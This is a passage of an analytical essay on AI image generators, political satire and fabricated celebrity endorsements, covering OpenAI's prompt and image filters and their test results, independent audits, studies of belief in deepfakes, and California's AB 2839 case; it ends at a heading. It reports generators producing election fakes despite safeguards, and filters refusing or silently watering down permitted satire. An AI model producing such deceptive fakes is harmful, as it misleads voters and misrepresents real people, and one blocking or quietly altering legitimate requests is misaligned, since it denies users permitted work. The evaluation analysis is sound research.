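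Midjourney's current guidelines do not name Xi or anyone else, but the company bars offensive images of any public figure. It also says that its list of rules is not exhaustive and that its decision-making "is not a democracy". This discretion would allow it to make the same choice again without changing the guidelines.

The two arguments are compatible because they are strongest for different pictures. The performers' case concerns realistic copies that could replace or misrepresent the real person, while the worry about a veto concerns criticism, much of which doesn't need realism. A rule can therefore require consent for a believable likeness and allow the puppet cartoon without it. The likeness clause in OpenAI's usage policies already works this way, since it applies only if the person has not consented and the picture could confuse people. That makes it the best starting point of the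 texts compared here, although the service terms partly undo it for anyone who uploads a photograph.

The rule would be better if it said "is likely to" instead of "could" and stated that recognisable satire and parody of public figures are welcome. It should also state separately that users may not show a real person backing a product, candidate or cause that the person has not backed, unless a reasonable viewer would see that the endorsement is a joke. That wording would cover both the Swift poster and a fake photograph without stretching the meaning of "impersonation".

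The mock advertisement would remain difficult under any such rule. It criticizes a powerful person, which is a reason not to require their consent, but it looks exactly like the false endorsement that consent is supposed to prevent. Requiring the billionaire's consent will block the parody, while a provider that doesn't require it will have to judge from the prompt and image how many people will mistake the parody for a real advertisement.

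## Applying the rule to a request: filters and their errors

Software has to make that judgement, and even rare errors add up. In November, OpenAI reported 4 billion images a week, or about 6,600 a second. If each image came from one request, a filter that wrongly stopped one request in 10,000 would make about 400,000 such mistakes a week.

### How OpenAI checks a request

The system card for Images 2.5, which OpenAI published on 8 September, describes three points at which the company can stop a picture:

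1. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, ChatGPT refuses it and the generator never runs.
2. If the request gets through, a second model examines everything that goes into the generator, both text and uploaded images. OpenAI calls this a safety reasoning model and trained it to consider what the user intends as well as what the policies forbid.
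3. The same model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it, and can still block it.

The system also considers prompts and uploads together, because an edit can be objectionable even if neither the prompt nor the upload is. A press photograph of a singer is harmless, and so is a request to change the writing on a shirt, but combining them could produce the candidate photo. OpenAI (2025) had already identified image editing as a new risk when it built image generation into GPT-4o.

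In OpenAI's April report on Images 2.0, an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 test images broke the rules. The prompt check caught 529 of these, the image check caught 598, and 27 got past both. The image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed, so a prompt can look innocent and still produce a forbidden image. The prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed.

### The adversarial test

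OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with adversarial prompts, which it wrote to produce pictures that break its rules. Each prompt had one of three outcomes. In a "safe generation", the user got an acceptable picture. In an "unsafe generation blocked", the safeguards prevented the user from getting a picture. In an "unsafe generation presented", the user got a picture that broke the rules.

Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The two categories most relevant to satire and fabricated endorsement had these results:

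| Category | Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Political | Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Political | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Other | Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Other | Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Other | Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

The "Other" group includes both religious satire and fabricated depictions of real people. OpenAI does not report these separately, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate for fabricated depictions from the table.

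The new models appear to do better than Images 2.0 in both categories, but none of the differences in how often they showed unsafe pictures was statistically significant. The political percentages are consistent with a set of 282 prompts that produced one unsafe picture from Sunburst, two from Flare and three from Images 2.0. If that is right, the test was too small to detect such an improvement, because even a model that showed no unsafe pictures would not have been significantly better than one that showed three.

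The percentages also look small partly because most of the prompts led to a safe picture. Among the political prompts that led to an unsafe one, Sunburst showed it about once in 27 times and Images 2.0 about once in ten. Changes in the prompts or the grading can affect the results as much as changes in the model. For example, Images 2.0 let through 0.9% in OpenAI's April test and 1.64% across all categories in September's.

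These figures do not cover Images 2.6, for which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card.

### Why the test does not measure wrongly blocked satire

Every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so a generator that refused every request would have shown no unsafe pictures and scored better on that measure than any of the three models. The system card reports no test of how often the filters block legitimate satire. To measure that, OpenAI would need to run a second set of prompts that its rules allow, such as several hundred requests for political cartoons, and count the refusals.

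In the "Other" group, where religious satire is a target, the test may even count a blocked cartoon of a greedy televangelist as a success.

A safe picture can also be a failure for the satirist. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn an adversarial request into a harmless one. In the April test, this reduced the share of generated pictures that broke the rules from 22.0% to 6.7%. But DALL·E 3's anonymous "political leader" with a ukulele would also have counted as safe, although the user had asked for Kim Jong-un.

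The table's one hint about refusals is in the "Other" group, where Flare blocked 20.6% of prompts, compared with 25.6% for Images 2.0, and produced correspondingly more safe pictures. Both changes were statistically significant, though OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons it made. Users may now get what they wanted more often, or the generator may equally be watering down more of their requests. The test doesn't distinguish between the two.

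### Outside audits

Independent testers have reported much higher failure rates. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, found in October 2026 that OpenAI's new image generator made images supporting false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026).

This figure and OpenAI's 0.35% measure different things, though they appear to conflict. OpenAI tested whether a picture broke its own policy, while NewsGuard tested whether a picture would help spread a falsehood. A picture can help spread a falsehood without breaking the policy, at least as OpenAI's grader applies it. I would not treat either figure as the generator's failure rate in ordinary use, since both sets of testers were trying to make it fail.

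In the nearest thing to a commercial test, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025, *Google Gemini’s Nano Banana Pro generated images*) gave Google's new generator 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and it produced a picture for all 30. A false claim about a brand need not involve a celebrity, so the result doesn't show how the generator would treat the supplement photo. But it suggests that Google's filters did little at the time to stop realistic pictures of events that never happened.

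The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, focused on fake evidence of election fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests between February and August 2026 in which every tool produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The centre repeated the test on six image generators in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company.

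OpenAI was the only company that improved its election safeguards. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the earlier tests, but by October it consistently answered the fraud prompts with cartoons. Meta AI's safeguards weakened, and it produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. Gemini's pictures became more realistic and lost their visible watermark, while the remaining generators changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

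NewsGuard's 80% figure and ChatGPT's cartoons date from the same month. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had become more careful about ballots and official documents, but not equally careful about candidates. If so, the Brennan Center's result offers little reassurance to a singer falsely shown in a campaign T-shirt, because the fakes it describes mostly show invented people and documents.

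OpenAI's filters used to be stricter about candidates. *Fake Image Factories*, a 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tried 40 prompts on each of four generators and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts. The rate was 59% for prompts about voting, but Verdict reported that ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates. In another early test, NewsGuard got false images from OpenAI's DALL-E for 2 of 20 prompts, compared with 9 for Midjourney and 16 for Grok. NewsGuard's prompts differed from those used in October 2026, so the rise from 10% to 80% is only approximate, but it is consistent with OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to stop blocking images of adults merely because they were public figures.

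### Over-refusal and uneven treatment

Most of these audits count a refusal as a success, so, like OpenAI's test, they don't detect mistaken refusals. A few researchers have used ordinary requests instead.

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned media references to the candidates into prompts and sent them to three generators every week for the last three months of the campaign. They found that Stability AI blocked prompts, while OpenAI blocked some and rewrote others to remove the politicians' names. A count of refusals alone would miss the rewritten prompts, although these also failed to give users a picture of the candidate they wanted.

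The same paper notes that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates. Because the rule blocked images of candidates regardless of purpose, the rejected requests must have included many jokes. The total doesn't show how many, so it is not a count of deceptions prevented.

Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators for pictures of fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Such a picture is closer to a fabricated endorsement than a fake ballot is, because a politician in a protest crowd appears to support the cause. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok allowed anything, Sora was highly restrictive and ChatGPT allowed about half. The results also varied with the person depicted.

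This unevenness is hard to defend if the requests differ only in the name. None of the published policies gives one senator more protection than another. Some of the fifteen may have used OpenAI's opt-out, which would be an innocent explanation for the differences there, but outsiders cannot check. The differences could also be due to chance. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes an experiment with 8,700 images of politicians from three generators, and warns that auditors need very large samples because so much of the output is random. A handful of refusals for one politician is therefore weak evidence of political bias.

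Partial refusals complicate the count further. When the Brennan Center requested a scene of someone tampering with postal ballots, Runway's generator drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. Ahmed objects that such substitutions are easy to reverse and would sometimes prefer a plain refusal. A satirist has a different reason to prefer a refusal, because a user can mistake an unannounced substitution for a clumsy drawing and not realize that the filter caused it.

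### What a filter's errors add up to

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests. Of these, 100 seek fabricated endorsements, 2,000 are satire that the rules allow, and 7,900 are for something else. Suppose also that the groups do not overlap, and that the filter stops 95% of the fabricated endorsements, 5% of the satire and 1% of the rest. It then blocks:

- 95 fabricated endorsements (95% of 100)
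- 100 pieces of satire (5% of 2,000)
- 79 other requests (1% of 7,900)

The filter blocks 274 requests in total, of which 95, or 35%, are fabricated endorsements. It is 19 times as likely to block a given fabricated endorsement as a given satirical request, but it still blocks slightly more satire because there are so many more satirical requests.

Changing one or two assumptions at a time shows which of them matter:

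| Assumption changed | Fabricated endorsements blocked | Satire blocked | Other requests blocked | Share of blocks that are fabricated endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 79 | 35% |
| Filter stops 99% of fabricated endorsements | 99 | 100 | 79 | 36% |
| Filter stops 99% of them, but also 10% of satire | 99 | 200 | 79 | 26% |
| Filter stops only 1% of satire | 95 | 20 | 79 | 49% |
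| 500 fabricated endorsements and 7,500 other requests | 475 | 100 | 75 | 73% |

Catching more of the fabricated endorsements hardly changes the share. If the provider does this by making the filter stricter for all requests, as in the third row, it stops four more fabricated endorsements but also blocks 100 more jokes. Reducing the error rate for satire raises the share much more, and so does a higher proportion of bad requests. The second effect is an argument for stricter filters where fabricated endorsements are common, such as in a tool for making advertisements.

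The assumption that one request in 100 seeks a fabricated endorsement is probably too high for a general image generator, which people also use for logos, diagrams and birthday cards. If only 10 in 10,000 requests sought one, about 5% of the blocks would be correct. Figures for requests are not public, but there is some evidence about what people post. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* summarises a study of 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit. About 5.86% of the election-related images were deepfakes, and most of those were benign or non-political. Harmful deepfakes received 0.12% of all views, although the realistic fabrications drew more engagement than the others.

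A filter can have a low share of correct blocks without being too strict. A cartoonist who is refused loses a few minutes, or at worst a picture, while a buyer who trusts a fake endorsement may lose money or take a harmful pill. A provider could reasonably accept several wrong blocks to prevent one such advertisement. But it should know roughly how many it is accepting, which it can't learn from a test made up entirely of adversarial prompts.

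How serious each error is also depends on what the filter does next. ChatGPT's cartoons are a milder response than a refusal, and someone who wanted a political cartoon may not notice the intervention, though someone making a deadpan parody would notice at once.

### Sorting the four specimens from the picture alone

A filter should be able to recognise the puppet cartoon because it is a drawing, the scene is impossible, and the senator is not recommending anything. The most likely error is that a filter wrongly blocks it because it blocks any politician in an unflattering scene. The filter can't verify a factual allegation in the caption, but that problem comes from the text and would arise without the picture.

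The supplement photo is also fairly easy to classify, because a famous face, a legible brand and a slogan together make an endorsement. The filter can't determine whether the endorsement is genuine, since an advertisement that the actor had agreed to would look the same. But few users have such an agreement, so a provider can refuse these pictures by default and let advertisers prove consent separately. This would block hardly any satire, though it would inconvenience some honest businesses.

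In the candidate photo, the filter can identify the singer and read the shirt, but the picture doesn't show whether the singer supports the candidate. A famous singer's endorsement is usually public, so a system that can search the web could often check, though the answer might change the next day. The filter should give the "satire" mark little weight, because if the mark were enough to get a picture approved, people fabricating endorsements would ask for it too.

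A filter that checks only for familiar elements cannot distinguish the mock advertisement from the supplement photo, because both show a famous person and a product in a realistic style. They differ only in the absurdity of the product. A model with broad general knowledge may detect that nobody sells solar-powered torches for use at midnight, but it could only guess whether a product that is merely ridiculous and expensive is a joke. Even a correct guess would establish only whether the picture contains a joke. The comedian and the razor company could submit the same request and receive the same picture, and the filter would have no basis for treating them differently.

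## Choosing a style: whether exaggeration keeps viewers from being misled

A provider that can't tell whether a request is a joke can change how the picture looks instead of refusing the request or granting it as asked. OpenAI did this in October, when ChatGPT answered the Brennan Center's election fraud prompts with cartoons. Visible exaggeration mostly keeps viewers from taking a picture for a record of events, but it is much less reliable at keeping them from believing a false endorsement.

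### Four kinds of exaggeration

"Exaggeration" covers at least four signals, and an image can have any of them without the others. Distorted features include the caricaturist's enlarged nose or tiny body. A cartoon rendering is visibly drawn, even if its proportions are accurate. An impossible scene shows something that could not physically happen, such as a living senator hanging from strings. An absurd claim is one that nobody should believe, such as an offer of a solar-powered torch for use at midnight, and it can appear in a picture that otherwise looks ordinary.

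| Signal | Puppet cartoon | Supplement photo | Candidate photo | Mock advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted features | Depends on the drawing | No | No | No |
| Cartoon rendering | Yes | No | No | No |
| Impossible scene | Yes | No | No | No |
| Absurd claim | No | No | No | Yes |

The puppet cartoon and the mock advertisement are almost opposites. The cartoon's scene is impossible, but it makes an accusation that newspapers make seriously, that senators serve the oil industry. The advertisement looks entirely real, and only its claim is absurd.

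Viewers need some knowledge of the subject to recognise an absurd claim, but not to see that a picture is a drawing. Distortion, cartoon rendering and an impossible scene suggest that the picture doesn't record an event, but they give little indication of whether the person approved of the picture. If the supplement seller replaced the photo with an accurate drawing of the actor holding the same jar, nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but many people would still assume that the seller had paid the actor. Only an absurd claim gives viewers a reason to doubt the endorsement, and only if the absurdity concerns what the person seems to endorse.

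People can also use a cartoon to make a serious claim. In 2024 a false rumour spread that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and people made AI images about it. Some were cartoonish and silly, but Fortune (2024) reported that many people felt the images perpetuated a damaging conspiracy theory about a community that had since received bomb threats. Adam Schiff, then a Democratic congressman, contrasted memes that are "obviously parody" with those obviously intended to deceive. The silliest Springfield images don't fit either description well, because their style was plainly unreal but some of the people sharing them presumably believed the rumour.

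The reverse combination is an unlikely scene in a realistic style. *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes an AI attack advertisement that put Republican congressman Thomas Massie in an invented romance with two prominent Democrats. Massie warned that it could mislead older voters. He lost his re-election campaign, but that doesn't show that the advertisement fooled anyone.

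### Satirical claims without the satire

The best numbers on how often people believe satire are for written satire. In 2019 Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, surveyed a panel of Americans every two weeks for six months. Each survey asked about ten false political claims from stories that people were sharing widely on Facebook. Of the 120 claims, 48 came from satirical news sites such as The Onion and the conservative-leaning Babylon Bee.

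*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) analysed answers from 480 Democrats and Republicans. On average, 7% called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for non-satirical falsehoods. Individual satirical claims ranged from under 3% to about 16%. Some of these answers are noise. In a similar survey, about 4% of people said "definitely true" to false claims that the researchers had invented and nobody had circulated. The 7% average is not far above that level, but 16% clearly is.

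Belief also depended on politics. Twenty per cent of Republicans, but 7% of Democrats, were certain that Representative Ilhan Omar had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act, a claim based on a Babylon Bee headline. The team's earlier essay, Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*, reported that at least 15% of Republicans confidently believed each of eight of the 23 falsehoods from The Babylon Bee. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law, a claim from The Onion. These figures sound worse than 7% because they cover only the most widely believed claims and the party more inclined to believe them.

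Participants in the survey saw each headline rewritten as a plain statement, without the satire or any pictures, for example that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had claimed not to speak English to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. Some may have heard the claim second-hand, and others may have guessed. The survey therefore can't show how many readers misunderstand a satirical article, let alone a cartoon. It is closer to a test of how people respond to an absurd claim repeated without the masthead, the picture or the joke. The mock advertisement would lose its context in much the same way if someone told a friend what the billionaire was now selling.

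Poulsen and colleagues found that false stories with more engagement on Facebook were more widely believed, and that this relationship was stronger for satire. At around 50,000 likes, comments and shares, people no longer disbelieved satire more than other falsehoods. The researchers could not tell whether popularity made claims more believable or believable claims became popular. In either case, absurdity did the least to prevent belief in the satire that reached the most people, which is worrying for any image that spreads widely.

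### Getting the joke but mistaking its target

People can also recognise satire and still misread it. On *The Colbert Report*, a late-night comedy programme, Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit and hardly ever broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 American students a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, a liberal radio host. Colbert introduced her as a "super liberal lefty" and claimed that conservatives were right and liberals wrong. The students rated how much they thought he meant what he said, and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

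The more conservative the students were, the more likely they were to say that Colbert only pretended to be joking and that he disliked liberals. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny. In an interview, WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre explained that conservatives understood Colbert was parodying a conservative but thought his real target was liberal thinking. This corrected many press reports, which had taken the findings to mean that conservatives missed the satire altogether.

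Political ideology had a modest effect, explaining about 6% of the variation in how sincere students thought Colbert was, beyond what sex, age, party and a few other characteristics explained. Unfamiliarity with the show was probably not the reason, since about 95% of the students watched it at least sometimes. But all the students saw the same clip, so LaMarre and colleagues could not tell whether a more exaggerated performance would have reduced misreading.

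It is unclear how this applies to still images. A picture may be easier to misread because it lacks the tone of voice and three minutes of context that a television clip supplies. But Colbert was ambiguous because he played the sort of person he was mocking, and most political cartoons don't do that. It would be hard to look at the puppet cartoon and think the cartoonist supported the senator.

The mock advertisement is much more like Colbert, because the billionaire appears to deliver the joke with a straight face. An admirer might find it very funny and conclude that the billionaire had made it. This person would know that the advertisement was a joke but still infer an endorsement, and would answer correctly if a survey's only question were "Is this satire?"

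### The Elizabeth Warren experiment

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger report the experiment that comes closest to varying how fake a depiction looks. In autumn 2020, they showed Americans an imitation social media feed. For some participants, the feed included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had run for president that year, as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a text headline. Others saw a comedy skit in which an obvious impersonator of Warren acted out the scandal.

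WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that in the final version of the study, with 5,724 participants, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The realistic footage of Warren was no more convincing than the text about her. In an earlier draft, described by Nieman Lab, the figures were 47% for video, 48% for audio, 43% for text and 30% for the skit.

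The skit figure is comparable only with the others from the draft. It was 17 points lower than the deepfake figure, so a visible impersonator helped a good deal. But three in ten people still thought the scandal was probably real. The researchers had written the scandals to sound plausible, and some viewers may have taken the skit for a comedian's version of a story they had missed, since late-night comedy is usually about real news.

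In a second experiment, participants tried to tell real news clips from deepfakes. WashU reports that 89% spotted a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% spotted one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. More sensational fakes were generally easier to spot. This result is encouraging for absurd satire in a realistic style, but a presidential resignation is a special case because everyone would have heard about it. Few people know offhand what a billionaire's companies sell, so they may find it harder to spot a fake about those products.

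People also disagree about what is too absurd to be true. In the draft, only 51% of Republicans accepted a real clip of Trump misnaming Apple's chief executive, compared with 87% of Democrats. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, a study of political images, found that participants often misclassified authentic pictures that conflicted with their partisan views. The mock advertisement could therefore fool the billionaire's critics as well as admirers, because it shows behavior they already expect.

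The evidence on Massie's concern about older people is mixed. Participants aged 65 or over detected the fake Warren scandal as well as younger ones did, though the scandal affected their feelings more. In the study of political images, older adults did worse.

### Realistic images and separate measures of belief

*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on still AI images. In it, 212 people in the United States saw 20 false headlines with Midjourney pictures, mixed with 20 true headlines with real photographs. They rated each picture from 0 to 10 on how realistic it was, how surprising it was, and then how much evidence it gave for its headline. Later they used the same scale to rate how much they believed the headline.

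For the false headlines, belief was about 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence. There was no detectable link between belief and how surprising the picture was. If the same is true of celebrities, satirists can't count on a startling photograph to make people doubt its caption.

The study by Guo and colleagues is weak evidence that exaggeration keeps viewers from being misled. They chose only pictures that imitated photographs, so they couldn't compare these with cartoons. Their headlines were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena, and a surprising picture of an animal is not necessarily absurd. They also measured realism by asking people, without making realistic and unrealistic versions of the same picture. A picture may look realistic because it shows something plausible, and that plausibility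 may have increased belief.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) separated three outcomes that other studies often combine: whether a video seems credible, whether it leaves a false belief, and what people think of the person in it. In the study, 802 Austrians each saw one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The real post showed her discussing Christianity in Europe. The other three falsely claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, using a misleading caption alone, crudely edited sound or a deepfake.

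Participants found the deepfake the least credible, about one point below the real video on a seven-point scale. Yet those who saw it agreed more strongly with the false claim that von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees, averaging 4.01 compared with 3.47 for the real video. They also rated her integrity lower, at 3.54 compared with 4.06. The crudely edited video increased the false belief at least as much (4.25), but did not significantly lower her integrity rating. None of the posts changed answers to three other false statements about the EU more generally.

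This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring inferred endorsement, because the question was what a real person favours, not whether the clip was genuine. The answers to those two questions differed. People who doubt a picture can still be misled about where someone stands, which is the risk in the candidate photo. But Weikmann and colleagues varied the editing technique and never tested a cartoon, and supporting a policy is different from recommending a product.

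No published experiment seems to have varied the style of an AI image of a public figure and measured inferred endorsement separately from belief that the event happened. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. A well-known actor who had agreed to take part could appear in four versions of an advertisement, as a photograph or a cartoon and with an ordinary or an absurd product. Each participant would see one version in a realistic feed, then say whether the scene had taken place, whether the actor had approved the advertisement, what they thought of the actor and the product, and, if they saw a joke, whom it was on. Matching versions with an unknown face would serve as controls. With about 200 people per version, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in assumed approval from 20% to 10% between two versions, but they would need more people to compare the results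 after subtracting the controls.

The cartoon style would most likely make viewers much less inclined to believe the scene happened but barely change whether they assume the person approved, while the absurd product would reduce both beliefs. If the cartoon style also reduced assumed approval, ChatGPT's cartoons would be a much better safeguard against fabricated endorsements than the present evidence suggests.

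### Changing opinions without being believed

Several experiments besides Clark and Lewandowsky's show that a fake can change viewers' opinions even when they don't believe it, which weakens the common defence that obvious fakes are harmless because nobody believes them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes one such experiment, by Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Representative Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol in January 2021. The Dutch one showed a moderate Christian Democrat giving an extreme speech against immigration.

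Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, though that may be too late if a vote is two days away.

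In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues tested 278 participants and found that a deepfake lowered opinions of a politician but not of the politician's party. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested 2,085 people and found that fake scandal videos substantially damaged a politician's reputation but text-only fakes did not. Dan also found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the harm, though the studies disagree about remedies.

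All these researchers used realistic footage, so their results may not apply to a drawing that nobody was meant to believe. People who watch the Pelosi video have the experience of seeing her say the words, even if they reject it a moment later, while a cartoon of her doesn't give them that experience.

This gap in the research matters because obvious fakes may be the more common kind. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) classified 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US election and judged 78% unrealistic. More of these flattered their subject than attacked it. Some used P'Nut, a squirrel famous on Instagram that officials had put down, to rally support for Trump. The paper points out that a voter can warm to a candidate without believing that the squirrel supported him. It didn't measure whether the images had this effect, and its sample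 came from a database of known incidents, so it may not represent what voters usually saw.

LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) makes a similar argument about an AI picture of British prime minister Keir Starmer in a rainbow hijab. Hardly anyone would think the picture was real, but it sends supporters a clear signal about politics, race and sexuality.

One reply is that satire is supposed to change opinions, and the Warren experiment supports it. In the draft, the deepfake lowered people's rating of Warren by about 4.5 points out of 100 compared with seeing nothing about her. In the final version, it did not do significantly more damage than an ordinary attack advertisement, and few people would ban attack advertisements for having that effect.

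But this reply only justifies changing people's opinions through criticism or ridicule. The Pelosi video contained no criticism of her. Her supporters presumably thought less of her because they saw her appear to take a position she did not hold. The Starmer picture is ridicule, however crude, so a provider that objects to it should rely on its rules about hateful content and not pretend that the picture might deceive someone.

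One test is whether the viewer's new opinion depends on a false belief about the person. A viewer of the puppet cartoon might decide that the senator is too close to the oil industry, and can check this against the senator's votes and donors. But a viewer who thinks better of a candidate because an image shows a singer wearing the T-shirt is relying on support the singer never gave, and a sillier drawing style would not change that.

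### Predictions for the cartoon and the advertisement

Almost nobody is likely to think that the puppet cartoon shows a real event or that the senator approved it. Some people may think less of the senator, as the cartoonist intends. The skit result suggests that a few may also take the accusation as established fact, so the accuracy of the caption matters more than how much the drawing exaggerates the senator's features. Visible alteration can help a defendant in a publicity case, but a provider that required distorted features would do little more to keep viewers from being misled, because the picture is already a drawing of a puppet.

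The mock advertisement will mislead more people. It looks like a photograph, and a picture of the billionaire holding the product seems to be good evidence that the billionaire sells it. Both qualities went with greater belief in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Using the range for satirical news as a rough guide, from under 3% to about 16% of people would be certain that the offer was real, and others would think it probable. The solar-powered torch should be near the bottom of that range, but a product that is only ugly and overpriced could easily be at the top or above it.

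A satirist who makes a parody advertisement featuring a billionaire would do better to exaggerate the claim than to redraw the picture as a cartoon. The slogan could have the billionaire boast that the product has never worked. No real seller would approve that line, so even someone scrolling quickly has a reason to doubt the endorsement. A cartoon would stop people thinking that the billionaire had posed for the picture, which hardly matters, but they would still wonder whether the product was for sale. It would also spoil the parody. Even with the exaggerated slogan, a devoted admirer may still think the billionaire is joking about a real product and try to order it.

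## Deciding whether a label is legally required

A satirist can label a picture instead of exaggerating it, and some laws require a label. China requires one on nearly every AI-generated image. The EU requires people to disclose realistic fakes, with a lighter duty for obvious satire. American states can usually require disclosures in advertisements, but federal judges have ruled against two states that tried to require them on political satire.

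### The Kamala Harris video

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. An AI copy of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said she had spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet". Elon Musk shared the video the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Musk did not mention that it was a parody, so his post lacked the label in Kohls's title.

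Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". On 17 September he signed two bills. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive election content, and AB 2655 to large platforms. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The Babylon Bee later joined him, as did Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to share this kind of satire.

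### AB 2839 and its condition for satire

AB 2839 made someone liable if four things were true:

1. They distributed digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record.
2. The media falsely showed a candidate, elected official or election official doing or saying something, or it falsely showed voting equipment.
3. It was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result.
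4. They acted knowingly and with malice during the 120 days before a California election. For content about officials and equipment, the period continued for 60 days afterwards.

Anyone who received the content could sue for damages.

Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a label stating that the media had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout. Its letters had to be at least as large as any other text, so on Kohls's video the label would have filled the whole frame.

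The law would have done little about fabricated endorsements. Taylor Swift was not a candidate or an official, so the law did not cover the Uncle Sam poster. It also covered only content that could hurt the candidate shown, and a fake endorsement usually flatters the candidate.

### Strict scrutiny

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. He ruled for Kohls and the other plaintiffs on 29 August 2025 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*.

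Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law, because AB 2839 singled out speech by its subject and treated speakers unequally. The law also punished only one side of an argument, since it allowed deceptive videos that helped a candidate. To pass this test, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

California met the first requirement. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can threaten elections, and mentioned the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which an imitation of Joe Biden urged people not to vote. But he thought California had narrower options. It could have prohibited only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm. It could also have relied on fact-checking and on existing legal claims such as defamation.

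The state's best reply came from its expert, who testified that deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for a government to answer them. The plaintiffs' expert said that X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections, and Grok already work as fact-checking tools at scale. Mendez found that California had not shown that such alternatives were inadequate.

His reasoning is convincing for the Harris video, because any well-known politician could answer such a video within hours. It is weaker for fabricated endorsements. Swift took more than three weeks to correct Trump's post, and defamation law rarely helps the person shown. A state with a narrow law about false endorsements would have a better case than California had.

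Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague. Whether a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders harms the candidate depends on who is watching. The state had argued earlier that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, but at the 2025 hearing its lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered the video.

### Compelled speech and the size of the label

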